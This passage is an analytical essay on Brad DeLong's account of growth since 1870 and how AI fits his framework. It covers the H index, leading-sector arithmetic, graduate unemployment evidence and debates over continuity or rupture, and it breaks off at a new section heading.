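# Brad DeLong on AI and the Long Twentieth Century of "Slouching Towards Utopia"

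## What the book says about growth since 1870

Brad DeLong is an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, who served as a deputy assistant secretary of the US Treasury in the Clinton administration. He was one of the first economists to keep a blog, and now writes a newsletter in which he often mentions AI.

DeLong's framework for writing about AI comes from *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), his history of what he calls the long twentieth century, from 1870 to 2010. DeLong argues that around 1870 humanity began to improve its technology several times faster than ever before, fast enough to end near-universal poverty. Anyone in 1870 who heard how rich the world would be by 2010 would have expected a utopia. That utopia did not come, because no society found a lasting answer to the question of who should benefit. In a podcast interview, *The Birth of Modern Prosperity*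 (2024), DeLong compares the economy to a pie. People learned to bake one large enough for everybody, but the supposedly easier problems of slicing and tasting it "continue to flummox us."

DeLong calls the long twentieth century the first century whose history was mainly economic. Before 1870 the economy changed too slowly for most people to notice within a lifetime, but afterwards it changed beyond recognition in every generation. Historians such as Eric Hobsbawm had written of a short twentieth century, from 1914 to 1991, centred on the contest between communism, fascism and liberal capitalism. DeLong considers that contest less important than the escape from poverty.

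### How invention became routine

Most accounts of modern growth start a century earlier, with the British Industrial Revolution. DeLong passes over it because it did so little for most people. In the 1871 edition of his economics textbook, the last he revised, John Stuart Mill still thought it "questionable" whether all the machines yet invented had lightened anybody's daily work. In *The Hinge of Human History*, DeLong compares Mill's doubt with the wage data. Robert Allen and colleagues estimate that working-class real wages in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing were lower in 1870 than 150 years earlier, and that London's were perhaps slightly higher. Gregory Clark estimates a larger rise for England, where wages by the 1860s were probably 50 percent higher than in the previous century. But England was the richest industrial country in the world, so even if Clark is correct, Mill was mostly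 right about everyone else.

In DeLong's account, the world of 1870 lacked a systematic way to invent. Thomas Newcomen had improved steam power, Richard Arkwright textiles and the Stephensons railways, each as an inventor-entrepreneur in one narrow line of business. Thomas Edison and others were the first to make a business of invention itself. Their industrial research laboratories brought engineers together and paid them to produce one new technology after another, so a firm with a laboratory no longer had to wait for a talented inventor to come along.

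An invention makes people richer only after somebody raises the money, builds the plants, trains the staff and finds the customers. The large modern corporation could do this repeatedly, and could also pay for the research. DeLong (2022), in a *“Slouching” Omission* post, reprints an article in which the economist William Janeway describes how American firms such as AT&T and DuPont spent part of their monopoly profits on central laboratories, whose discoveries then extended the firms' hold on their markets.

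Globalization meant that a technique developed in one country could soon be in use on several continents. Iron-hulled steamships and railways made it cheap to move goods and people, and submarine telegraph cables let buyers and sellers deal with each other across oceans. In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, a line-by-line commentary on the book's opening, DeLong writes that the three institutions together "rationalized and routinized" the whole chain from discovery to worldwide deployment.

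Markets had existed for thousands of years by 1870, but while technology barely advanced, merchants could only supply luxuries to the rich and conveniences to a small middle class. Once laboratories and corporations existed, the same pursuit of profit drew money and talent into making ordinary people more productive.

DeLong's explanation for why all this happened around 1870 is tentative. Like the business historian Alfred Chandler, he treats the American corporation and its laboratories as partly an accident of conditions after the Civil War, since nothing similar grew up in Britain or France. In *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress* (2022), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he also credits the big investment banks of Germany and the United States, which matched savers with people who had ideas. But he says he could never prove the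 point to his own satisfaction.

### Measuring the acceleration

To put a number on the change, DeLong uses a rough index of humanity's deployed technology, which he calls H:

H = y√P

Here y is average world income per person and P is world population, and DeLong sets H equal to 1 in 1870. Making H proportional to income is only a convention, but using the square root of population is a real choice. DeLong (2024), in *Social Theory for the Mid-21st Century*, a lecture to philosophers and political scientists, defends it by considering the alternatives. Leaving population out would imply that keeping 8 billion people at today's standard of living takes no more skill than keeping 400 million there, as if land and minerals were never scarce. Multiplying by the whole population would treat ideas as everything and the work of individual hands and brains as nothing. DeLong calls the square root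 "a compromise in the middle" and offers to give it up for anything better.

Under the formula, the growth rate of H equals the growth rate of income plus half the growth rate of population. In the book's figures, world population rose from about 7 million in 6000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, a factor of 24, while average income stayed at about $900 a year. H therefore rose by the square root of 24, or about 4.9 times, from 0.051 to 0.25. The entire gain went to supporting more people, which is the trap Thomas Malthus described at the end of the eighteenth century.

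The same example shows how little evidence supports H. Nobody has counted ancient inventions. For any age in which income hardly moved, H is just the square root of a population estimate, which is itself a guess. DeLong acknowledges this, and jokes that only "a foolhardy idiot" would commit himself to such figures.

The lecture gives values for four dates. Each annual growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the value rose, divided by the number of years. In the last row, a 23-fold rise over 154 years gives ln(23)/154 = 3.14/154, or 2.0% a year.

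| Period | H at start and end | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC to 1500 | 0.07 to 0.4 | 0.04% | about 1,800 years |
| 1500 to 1870 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.25% | about 280 years |
| 1870 to 2024 | 1 to 23 | 2.0% | about 34 years |

The book divides the middle period in two, with growth of 0.15% a year until 1770 and 0.45% during the Industrial Revolution. It puts the index H at 21.5 in 2010, which DeLong describes as 140 years of growth at 2.1%. (Growth at 2.1% compounds to about 18, and reaching 21.5 takes 2.2%, but the index is so crude that the difference hardly matters.) World population grew about sixfold over the same years, so DeLong divides 21.5 by the square root of 6 to find the rise in average income, and gets 8.8.

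Growth at least quadruples after 1870 whether the index omits population or counts it in full instead of using its square root. On the book's own figures, annual growth rises from about 0.2% in 1770–1870 to 1.6% afterwards if population is left out, and from about 0.7% to 2.9% if it is counted in full.

The formula also explains why DeLong puts the turning point of history in 1870 rather than 1770. Average income stands still when population grows twice as fast as H. During the Industrial Revolution, H grew 0.45% a year, so population growth of 0.9% would have been enough to keep average income flat, and moderately well-fed families can easily manage that. After 1870, H grew 2.1% a year, and population would have had to grow 4.2% to have the same effect, far faster than the world has ever seen. If the earlier pace had continued, DeLong reckons, the world of 2010 would have been a "Permanent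 Steampunk World" of 7 billion people with roughly the technology of 1910, about half of them living on $2 a day.

The series is less reliable for recent years. In later posts DeLong sometimes dates the break to 1875, which does not affect the argument, but he also puts today's H at 27 instead of 23, which might. Measured from the book's 21.5 in 2010, a value of 23 implies growth of only about 0.5% a year since then, close to the pace of the Industrial Revolution, while 27 implies about 1.5%. These figures come from separate documents and rest on separately rounded guesses, so they cannot show which rate is closer to the truth. H is therefore a poor measure of whether technology has slowed since 2010, even if it works well for comparing 1870 with 1500.

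### Two maxims and a shotgun marriage

Growth since 1870 created enough wealth for everyone but did not bring utopia. DeLong explains this failure through two thinkers, giving each a maxim adapted from the Bible.

The economist Friedrich Hayek saw that a market economy "crowdsources" solutions by giving people everywhere a reason to use what they know, without anyone in charge having to know it all. DeLong calls that insight genius, but he calls Hayek an idiot for concluding that people should accept whatever the market hands out and stop asking for social justice, because any attempt to provide it would destroy the market's ability to create wealth. DeLong sums up Hayek's conclusion in the first maxim, "The market giveth, the market taketh away; blessed be the name of the market."

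Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that people will never accept a market in which the only rights are property rights, and property is worth something only if it helps make what people with money want to buy. People believe they also have rights to a community, a fitting income and steady work. DeLong attributes to Polanyi the maxim "The market was made for man, not man for the market." The maxim doesn't specify which people count or what they are owed, and DeLong presents much of the century's politics, from the New Deal to fascism and Soviet communism, as a fight over those questions.

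DeLong thinks the best answer so far was the social democracy that North America and Western Europe had for about thirty years after the Second World War. He calls it a "shotgun marriage" of Hayek and Polanyi, blessed by John Maynard Keynes. Markets still directed most production, while governments added social insurance and used Keynes's economics to keep employment high.

In a draft of the book's conclusion, posted with his *Elevator Pitches* for it, DeLong says that the marriage "failed its own sustainability test." After a generation of fast growth, voters expected it to continue, so the setbacks of the 1970s felt like betrayal. Many people also thought it unfair for the state to give those they considered less deserving the same benefits as themselves. The turn to freer markets that followed did no better. In his 2022 slides for *Slouching Towards Utopia*, DeLong writes that in the rich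 countries this neoliberalism kept only one of its promises, to make the rich richer.

### Why the story stops in 2010

The slides divide the long century into five periods, ending with "The Age of Neoliberalism, 1975-2010." The entry after that reads "???, 2010-?"

In the conclusion, DeLong names four developments that ended the era. German and Japanese industry had successfully challenged America's technological lead by 1990. Religious violence returned to the centre of world politics in 2001. The recession that began in 2008 showed that governments had forgotten Keynes's lessons or lacked the will to apply them. And from about 1989, when the science became clear, the world failed to act decisively on global warming. Underlying these developments, productivity growth in the rich countries had begun to stall, and after 2010 they could not return to anything near their average pace since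 1870. DeLong treats Donald Trump's election in 2016 as confirmation that the old pattern would not return.

DeLong uses different kinds of evidence to date the two ends of the period. He dates the beginning by a worldwide jump in the growth of technology, and the end largely by politics and by growth around the North Atlantic, which is only part of what H measures. A reader could accept 1870 and still doubt 2010, and whether the 140 years form a single era is in dispute. DeLong has also weakened his own case a little. In the post that reprints Janeway, he calls it an error to have left the productivity slowdown "largely unaddressed," and agrees that the decline of the great corporate laboratories was a key part of the disappointment of those decades.

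### Technology as a *deus ex machina*

The most serious objection to the book comes from Merchant (2024), a historian of science, who argues in *Science, Technology, and Utopia* that DeLong makes technology the main cause of growth without asking what causes technology to change. She wants to know why investment in productive machinery rose around 1870, and suggests that the abolition of American slavery may have contributed. She also objects to treating new technology as a gain in power for humanity as a whole, when much of it has increased the power of some people over others. She is unimpressed by H, which in her view DeLong simply made up.

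In *Response to Comments on Slouching Towards Utopia*, DeLong (2024) accepts the main criticism. He agrees that technology in the book is a *deus ex machina* that arrives after 1870 and doubles humanity's productive power every generation, and that he gave no sense of how people have chosen which technologies to develop or who should carry the burdens. He attributes this to length, since early drafts described twenty technologies and only two examples survived the cuts, Nikola Tesla and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In his defence, he cites his 89-year-old mother-in-law, who left school at 16 to look after her younger siblings and values her washing machine above everything else she owns. He stands by the larger story because he thinks it is the "least-false" one available.

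DeLong had already conceded something similar to the translator Arthur Goldhammer, who complained that the research laboratory almost disappears after the book's opening pages. Goldhammer pointed especially to the Second World War, when university science grew to industrial scale and industry took up basic research. In an earlier *“Slouching” Omission* post, DeLong suggests that this omission may be the book's biggest flaw.

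Merchant's criticism seems right, except that the three institutions do explain why inventions began to come faster. They do not explain why people invented these things and not others, or why the pace stayed near 2% for so long. Without an explanation for that steady pace, the book gives no grounds for predicting the speed of whatever comes next.

AI was not part of DeLong's original argument. The introduction and conclusion, where he sets out the thesis, do not mention it. The closest they come is a remark that farmers and factory workers are now "increasingly programmers of robots," and Aristotle's fantasy of robot blacksmiths that would make slaves unnecessary. Timing explains much of the omission, since the book came out in September 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. DeLong told Cowen on November 1 that the world was already well into an "info-biotech economic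 revolution."

The book does leave room for AI, though. DeLong divides the long century into 33-year doublings. Industry and global trade had remade the leading economies by 1903, mass production by 1936, suburban mass consumption by 1969 and microelectronics by 2002. The next date in the series would be 2035.

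## AI as the latest wave to remake a fifth of the economy

Average productivity can double in a generation while most people's work improves far less. In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air* (2025), a draft lecture for his Berkeley students, DeLong estimates that every thirty years since 1870, about four-fifths of the world economy has become roughly 25% more productive, or 0.8% a year. The other fifth, the leading sector, has become five times as productive, or 5.4% a year. The work in this sector changes from one generation to the next, and DeLong thinks it now includes much of the desk work that educated people do.

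### The arithmetic of the rule

The doubling comes from weighting each part by its size at the start:

0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 + 1 = 2

This sum values everything at the old prices, and the old prices cannot last. Once a product takes a fifth of the labor it used to, competition makes it cheaper, and the extra units are worth less to buyers than the first ones were. Suppose instead that people keep spending a fifth of their income on the leading sector's products, however cheap these become. The way to combine the two gains is then to multiply them, each raised to the power of its share of spending:

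1.25^0.8 × 5^0.2 ≈ 1.65

DeLong does not make this second calculation, which implies growth of about 1.7% a year. At that rate productivity takes 42 years to double, so whether it doubles in thirty years depends on how one weights the sectors. Growth of 2% a year, his usual round figure, would multiply productivity by 1.81 in thirty years, about midway between the two answers.

DeLong has also changed the inputs. Two weeks after the lecture, in panel remarks he published as *The State of the National Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* (2025), he put growth at 1% a year in the ordinary four-fifths of the economy and 5% in the leading fifth. He returned to the rule in a June 2026 post, "Ask Not for Whom the Schumpeterian Creative-Destruction Bell Tolls This Time." According to Personal Learnings' *Grasping Reality*, an online digest of DeLong's newsletter, that post has the four-fifths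 gaining about 50% in each wave, double the earlier figure. The table shows both calculations for all three versions over thirty years, assuming that the leading fifth still quintuples in the June 2026 version.

| Version | Four-fifths | One-fifth | Sum at old prices | Constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 lecture | × 1.25 | × 5 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| October 2025 panel | × 1.35 | × 4.3 | 1.94 | 1.70 |
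| June 2026 post | × 1.5 | × 5 | 2.20 | 1.91 |

The June figures imply more than a doubling by DeLong's own method, and nearly a doubling if spending shares are held constant. They are hard to reconcile with *CROSSPOST* (2026), in which DeLong wrote three months earlier that four-fifths of the economy grows about 1% a year. At that rate, a 50% gain takes 41 years.

The rule is probably only a sketch, since the lecture contains no industry-by-industry data, so none of this matters much. One reader thought the rule too tidy for recent decades, pointing out that computing technology has improved by 35 to 50% a year, while it is hard to find even 0.8% in transport.

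### Where the quarter comes from

In the lecture, DeLong writes that people in the leading sector who "tried to do the old thing in the old way" would end up with real incomes only about a quarter of what they would have expected. He doesn't derive the figure, but the two growth factors give the same result.

Take a knitter who makes one pair of stockings an hour while competitors with new machines make five. Competition pushes the price of a pair down to a fifth of an hour's wage. A loaf of bread that used to cost an hour's wage comes from the ordinary part of the economy, so its price falls only to 1/1.25, or 0.8, of an hour's wage. An hour of old-fashioned knitting used to buy one loaf. Now it buys 0.2/0.8 of a loaf:

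1.25 / 5 = 0.25

The fraction depends on the comparison. A knitter who also buys the cheap new goods, spending a constant share of income on each type of good, keeps about a third of the old standard of living (1.65/5). The same knitter earns a fifth as much as a neighbor who adopted the new machines. All these calculations assume that prices fall as far as costs do, but a firm with a patent or a monopoly can delay that.

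DeLong thinks the same change is very good for people who find a way to take advantage of it. For most others, work changes somewhat and about a fifth of what they consume changes completely, largely for the better. This is his version of creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for growth that destroys old industries and jobs as it creates new ones.

### From steam to knowledge work

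Each new leading sector brings a new mode of production, a term DeLong adapts from Marx for a way of organizing work around a period's main technologies. He lists five since 1870:

- Steampower, the economy of coal, iron, railways and textile machinery.
- Applied-Science, in which the new research laboratories fed industries such as electricity and chemicals.
- Mass Production, the economy of Ford's assembly line.
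- Globalized Value-Chain, in which firms divide the making of one product among many countries.
- Attention Info-Bio Tech, which on his newsletter's front page DeLong describes as the mode that the leading edge "is moving into." AI is one part of it, alongside biotechnology and the business of capturing people's attention.

Steampower was already well established in 1870, so the list contains four changes of mode in about 155 years, the last of them unfinished. One change about every 39 years is somewhat slower than the rule. In the century before 1870 the process was slower still, and it was confined to the lands within about 400 miles of Dover and their offshoot in North America. The leading sectors there took a hundred years to raise their productivity fivefold, or 1.6% a year.

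In *Contra Marx, the Record Since 1870 Is Rotating Upheavals in Leading Sectors*, DeLong argues that upheaval from new technology has moved from sector to sector while institutions lagged behind, rather than overturning a whole society at once as Marx expected. Most people in any generation could therefore watch it happen to others, as educated people usually did.

DeLong thinks it is now knowledge workers' turn to have their work remade by technology. In the lecture he compares himself and his fellow intellectuals to the stockingers of the 1770s, English stocking-knitters whose trade later supplied many of the machine-breaking Luddites. In the June post, as Personal Learnings summarizes it, he uses the weavers of Silesia instead. According to the same summary, he thinks knowledge work is vulnerable because many white-collar tasks have turned out to have low Kolmogorov complexity. In computer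 science, Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce a given output, so DeLong is claiming that work that seemed to need years of training can be done with a fairly short set of instructions. In *CROSSPOST*, he introduces an essay by the writer and programmer Paul Ford, who describes using a $200-a-month AI subscription to do software work that would once have cost six figures.

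In the June post, DeLong also answers people who feel that AI has no precedent, among them the historian Adam Tooze. In *What times are these*, Tooze describes an "intense sense of rupture" connected with preparing a short talk on AI and American capitalism. DeLong replies that everyone in the path of creative destruction feels this way, as the weavers did. He may well be right about the feeling, but if intellectuals would feel a rupture whether or not there was one, their feeling isn't evidence for either side.

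He advises them to become the people who can work the new tools. He told the panel about a Berkeley political economy student who graduated in 2007 and kept his job through the financial crisis, when other young hires lost theirs, because he could make Excel "get up and dance." DeLong's brother, who went to Wall Street, considers a seminar on medieval witchcraft the most useful course he took. It prepared him for quarterly earnings calls by teaching him to work out what had really happened from documents full of falsehoods.

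### Coal or horse?

In March 2026 the journalist Annie Lowrey suggested in *The Atlantic* that people worried about their jobs should ask whether they were coal or a horse. As *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts, the economist Wassily Leontief had already used horses in 1966 to warn of what technology might do to workers, after the US horse population had fallen 85% in fifty years. By 1982, with unemployment above 10%, Leontief seemed to be right, but then the long rise in unemployment stopped.

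DeLong wrote *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026) as the answer he wished he had given when Lowrey telephoned him. Thomas Newcomen's engines of about 1750 turned 0.5% of the energy in coal into useful work. James Watt's managed 2% by 1800, and the best engines reached 20% by 1900. A given job then needed only a fortieth as much coal, but the world burned far more coal overall because cheaper steam power was worth using for many more things. William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, and economists call it Jevons's paradox. Steam engines increased the use of coal, but they replaced horses. Watt defined horsepower as a sales device, to tell mine owners how many horses each engine would replace.

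Coal and horses differ in two ways that DeLong's discussion does not separate. Steam engines still needed coal, however efficient they were, but they did not need horses. A worker can be like coal only if the new method still uses that kind of worker. In the late 1920s, AT&T employed 200,000 women to plug cables into switchboards. Automatic switches did not need these operators, so growth in the number of telephone calls could not have saved the job.

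If the new method still needs the worker, employment depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. Under DeLong's rule, output per worker quintuples, so the quantity sold must also quintuple to keep employment level. If people go on spending a fifth of their income on the leading sector's products, the sector keeps its fifth of the workforce. If they want those products only in fixed proportion to everything else, its share drops from 20% to about 6%.

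DeLong regards programming as a Jevons case so far. Each generation of tools made useful software cheaper, and demand for software and for people who could produce it kept growing. He doesn't think this can continue forever, because if people kept spending a larger share of their income on something as it got cheaper, they would eventually spend all their income on it. Farming shows how a whole category of work can shrink. In 3000 BC, only about a fifth of the workforce did anything else, and by DeLong's reckoning that share has since nearly quintupled. The people no longer needed in the fields found other work, though not always with decent pay or security.

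In the short to medium run, software engineers, many analysts and some doctors and designers look like coal to DeLong, because AI makes them more productive and widens what they can take on. Over a longer period, any particular set of tasks may be replaced, as horses were, and he sees no reason why knowledge work should be exempt. This is sensible, but without dates it is not much help to a twenty-two-year-old choosing a career, who needs to know whether the long run starts in five years or in thirty.

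### What has happened to young workers so far

DeLong did not at first blame AI for the trouble graduates were having. In June 2025, in *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, he compared chatbots with Excel and expected them to have a minimal effect on measured GDP in the short and medium run. The next month, he wrote that policy uncertainty was "almost surely" behind most of graduates' discontent, in a post whose opening June Zaccone reposted in *One economist on AI and jobs* (2025).

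*Top economist Brad DeLong to recent college grads* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the mechanism. Firms unsure about tariffs, immigration and inflation put off decisions, so they keep their current staff and postpone hiring, which hurts people who have no job yet. The July post also quoted evidence against AI as the cause. Unemployment was low among new graduates in accounting and business analytics, which looked exposed to automation, but it was 7% or more in computer science and graphic design, which look just as exposed. DeLong did accept that AI played an indirect role, because technology firms were spending on chips and treating junior staff as a cost they could postpone.

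By the October panel, DeLong had changed his view somewhat, and he said that for the first time college graduates looked to be "in the bullseye." Recent graduates then had an unemployment rate of 4.8%, against 4.0% for all workers, and he said he would have expected about 3.3% for them. By his own rule of thumb, the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 is usually a quarter of the way from the rate for all graduates (2.7%) to the rate for all young workers (7.4%), which would be 3.9%. Their unemployment was unusually high by either benchmark, though the gap was smaller by the second.

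DeLong agreed with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a fellow panelist, that hiring had fallen sharply in the jobs most exposed to AI. But he did not think AI had yet made anyone so productive that firms needed fewer people. Employers expected that to happen within three or four years and were hiring accordingly. This was puzzling because a firm planning for a smaller workforce should dismiss its expensive veterans and hire cheap young people who know the new tools. DeLong thought firms avoided this partly to preserve their employees' belief in a long-term relationship. He also likened hiring a well-paid worker to buying an expensive machine with a fifteen-year life, which is worth delaying while the future is unclear.

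On this account, AI is one of the things firms are uncertain about, so the July contrast between uncertainty and AI largely disappears. The question also becomes much harder to settle with data, because firms stop hiring whether they are waiting to see what AI can do or what tariffs will do.

The gap has grown since. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites New York Federal Reserve figures for June 2026 of 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers. In a ZipRecruiter survey also cited by OPB, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, though applicants have little way of knowing why employers didn't call back. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) argues that graduates' position has really changed, but that there is no "job apocalypse."

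There are good reasons to doubt that AI explains most of the gap. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* shows that graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before businesses made much use of AI, and that the most exposed college majors have not consistently done worst. *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, reports that unemployment among 15- to 18-year-olds rose 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points for recent graduates. Few teenagers do office work that a chatbot could take over. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in Fortune (2026) that the industries most exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to interest rates, trade disputes and slower immigration.

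The best evidence on the other side comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who in 2025 compared workers of different ages in the same occupation. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* discusses their work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 6% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment held steady or grew for older workers in the same jobs and for workers of all ages in jobs with little exposure. Overall employment kept growing robustly, but employment of young workers as a group had stagnated since late 2022.

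Comparing age groups within an occupation rules out explanations that should affect everyone in it equally. It does not fully answer Slok's argument, because a hiring freeze falls on the young whatever its cause. An economy-wide freeze would also have hurt young people in jobs with little exposure to AI, but employment in those jobs grew about as fast for young workers as for older ones. However, a freeze concentrated in the exposed industries, as Slok's argument implies, could produce the same pattern as AI.

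## Whether AI continues the era or breaks from it

*Slouching Towards Utopia* ends its long twentieth century in 2010, but DeLong's later posts trace the same growth process from 1870 to AI. He can do both because he dates political and technological eras separately. One version of his slides for the book lists political orders and modes of production side by side. The political list ends in question marks after 2010, while the list of modes continues from a Global Value-Chain mode that begins in 2003 to a tentative "Information-Bio Economy Mode?" in 2036.

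DeLong's 2024 lecture on social theory offers a way to combine the two. He compares a society's technology to hardware and its institutions to software that people must rewrite whenever the hardware changes. In those terms, the software failed around 2010 while the hardware kept changing. The lecture also depends on growth continuing, because DeLong tells his audience that 2055 will be as far from 1905 technologically as 1905 was from 3000 BC. That is roughly right if H, his index of deployed technology, grows 2% a year throughout. H would then rise about 20-fold from 1905 to 2055, compared with 29-fold from 3000 BC to 1905.

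The political era ended before ChatGPT existed, so AI can neither continue it nor break from it. AI could still continue or break from the growth process, in which technology doubles about once a generation as one leading sector follows another.

### Did the era end in the 1970s?

In *The two twentieth centuries*, the economics writer Ryan Avent doubts that 1870 to 2010 was a single economic era. He admires DeLong's book and accepts its starting date, but he thinks the era ended in the 1970s and calls 2010 "a little arbitrary."

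In Avent's account, growth after 1870 came from making things at enormous scale with ever more energy, while strong unions and governments committed to full employment eventually spread the gains. This could not last. Rich countries wanted to keep well-paid factory jobs in an open world economy, but poorer countries wanted to industrialize too. Pollution and the oil shocks also turned people against energy-hungry growth. Many of the great inventions had matured, and computing, their natural successor, followed different economic rules. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so charging for it shuts out people who could have used it, but someone still has to pay for writing it. Avent takes this point from a paper by Lawrence Summers and DeLong, who wrote that the new economy might need new kinds of institutions.

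Avent thinks nobody built them. He wonders whether people now live in something like DeLong's Permanent Steampunk World, where one set of marvels should have given way to the next but never did.

Avent is persuasive about the rich countries, but H measures technology in use across the whole world. A Chinese factory that installs thirty-year-old machinery raises H just as a new invention does, so world growth could stay near 2% after the leading economies had slowed. This helps DeLong defend his dates but somewhat weakens his argument about AI. If much of the growth since the 1970s came from catching up, a steady H does not show that research laboratories kept up their old pace. If Avent is right, AI might be the successor that was missing for fifty years.

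### An interface to the collective mind

DeLong's case for continuity begins with his view that an individual brain is not much use alone. Personal Learnings summarizes an example from his 2026 Hicks lecture at Oxford, in which even an expert survivalist left naked in the wilderness slowly starves. In DeLong's view, people are powerful because they pool what they know. He calls the result the anthology super-intelligence, meaning all the knowledge that humanity holds in writing, tools, markets and institutions. In an introduction to slides by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, DeLong dates it from about 3000 BC, when writing and calculation first connected people across distance and time.

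DeLong sees large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained to predict text that power chatbots and AI agents, as a new and imperfect way to consult this collective mind. A lecture outline he posted in June 2025 is subtitled "We don't need to build superintelligence because we did it."

He also draws on Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell. Their 2025 paper with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compares the models to markets and bureaucracies. A price compresses countless facts about costs and wants into one number, and a government's categories do something similar to a population. Both lose most of the detail, but they let millions of strangers coordinate. An LLM compresses the written record, so a person who asks one for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands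 of earlier job applicants. DeLong calls markets and bureaucracies "slow AI," and LLMs are the newest and fastest of these systems.

The comparison supports the case for continuity less than it first appears to. Farrell and colleagues group the models with writing, print and markets, and expect their effects to differ markedly from those of steam or electricity. DeLong's series of waves begins with steam and electricity. Writing changed how people did almost everything over thousands of years, rather than making one-fifth of the economy five times as productive. Farrell and colleagues themselves say that thinking of the models as cultural technologies increases their potential impact.

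DeLong also thinks the great rupture has already happened. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machines smarter than people make the future impossible to foresee. Shalizi replied in a 2010 blog post that the singularity had already happened and was the industrial revolution. DeLong makes a similar point in the 2024 lecture, suggesting that people in Silicon Valley who predict a singularity would struggle to grasp how far the world has come since 1500. On their podcast, *"Hexapodia" Is the Key Insight*, he and Noah Smith reject Vinge's version, partly because growth that looks explosive may level off. Farrell and Shalizi renewed the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they warn that sweeping visions of how AI will transform the world are more likely to mislead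 smart people than to guide policy.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI would be the first technology to transform human life, but a poor argument against a second rupture. By DeLong's figures, the growth of technology jumped from 0.45% to 2.1% a year around 1870. An economist in 1860 who extrapolated from the previous century would have underestimated the new growth rate by a factor of nearly five.

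### Spreadsheet or microprocessor?

In June 2025, DeLong argued that AI models were like Excel, which changed office work, rather than like superintelligence or the microprocessor, which ended up inside almost everything. But he added, "Or am I wrong?"

This is hard to reconcile with what he told his students four months later, when he said a wave that quintuples productivity would reach knowledge workers. A tool like the spreadsheet would not remake a fifth of the economy, as such a wave does. DeLong has made two arguments for continuity, one in which AI is a modest tool and one in which it is part of a full-sized wave. By June 2026 he was mostly making the second.

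The first rests on a theory of how LLMs work that DeLong set out in April 2025 in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs*. (MAMLM, for "Modern Advanced Machine-Learning Model," is his preferred name for what others call AI.) He treated a model as a mathematical function that takes in a string of words and returns a likely continuation. Apart from boilerplate and cliché, nearly every passage of any length is new, so the model cannot look up the answer and must instead find similar passages in its training data and average what came after them. More computing power makes the averaging finer, but he thought it highly likely that this "will have limits rather than grow to the sky." He preferred to see the model as a summary of what people typically say in similar situations, and he did not regard that as thinking.

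### A possible sixth magic

DeLong has left open the possibility that AI breaks from the era, in an exchange with the economist and Noahpinion writer Noah Smith. At the end of 2022, Smith described three "magics", or ways people learn about the world. The first was recorded history, which let discoveries accumulate. The second was science, which finds simple laws through experiment. The third was AI, which uses patterns too complicated for anyone to write down to predict things like language that seem to obey no simple law.

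DeLong (2025), in *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?*, reprints his original reply with a new introduction. He counts five magics before AI: toolmaking, language, writing, exchange (which grew from gifts into markets) and science. He answers "Perhaps" to whether AI is the sixth, saying the first five changed the world in a way that AI was "not yet proven" to have done. In the introduction, written nearly three years later, he still calls AI "as likely to be a wishful mnemonic as a genuine Sixth Magic."

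Taken literally, those are even odds that AI belongs with writing and science. DeLong probably didn't mean it as a forecast, but he is still treating AI as potentially far more important than Excel.

Even a powerful new technology need not bring fast growth. According to Personal Learnings' summary of the Hicks lecture, technology advanced about 0.007% a year in the tens of thousands of years before writing and about 0.026% a year from then until 1310. The later rate was nearly four times as fast but still far too slow for anyone to notice. Science was well established by 1700, but growth did not reach 2% a year until after 1870, when the research laboratory, the corporation and the global market came together.

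### When AI does the research

The best case for a break starts from DeLong's own account of 1870. If organized research is the source of the waves, then AI that can do research changes that source, not just one sector. Some of that research is on AI itself, so each generation of systems can help build a better one. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) profiles Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist now leading research at the AI company Anthropic, who warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

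AI models can already do a good deal of work alone. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said in September 2026 the range of tasks they can complete on their own doubles about every four to seven months, according to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), a report on a discussion at Harvard.

Mathematics gives clearer evidence about research, since a proof is either correct or not. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI had already proved a famous result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a lecture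 to economists, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who said some of his colleagues were exhilarated but thought most were "feeling grief."

Economists have begun to say similar things about their own work. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with thirty-five when he ran it. He considers deciding what the council should do next a separate and more important question. He reports that the reaction to an earlier version of his claim was generally negative, including from friends and former colleagues.

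### Weak links

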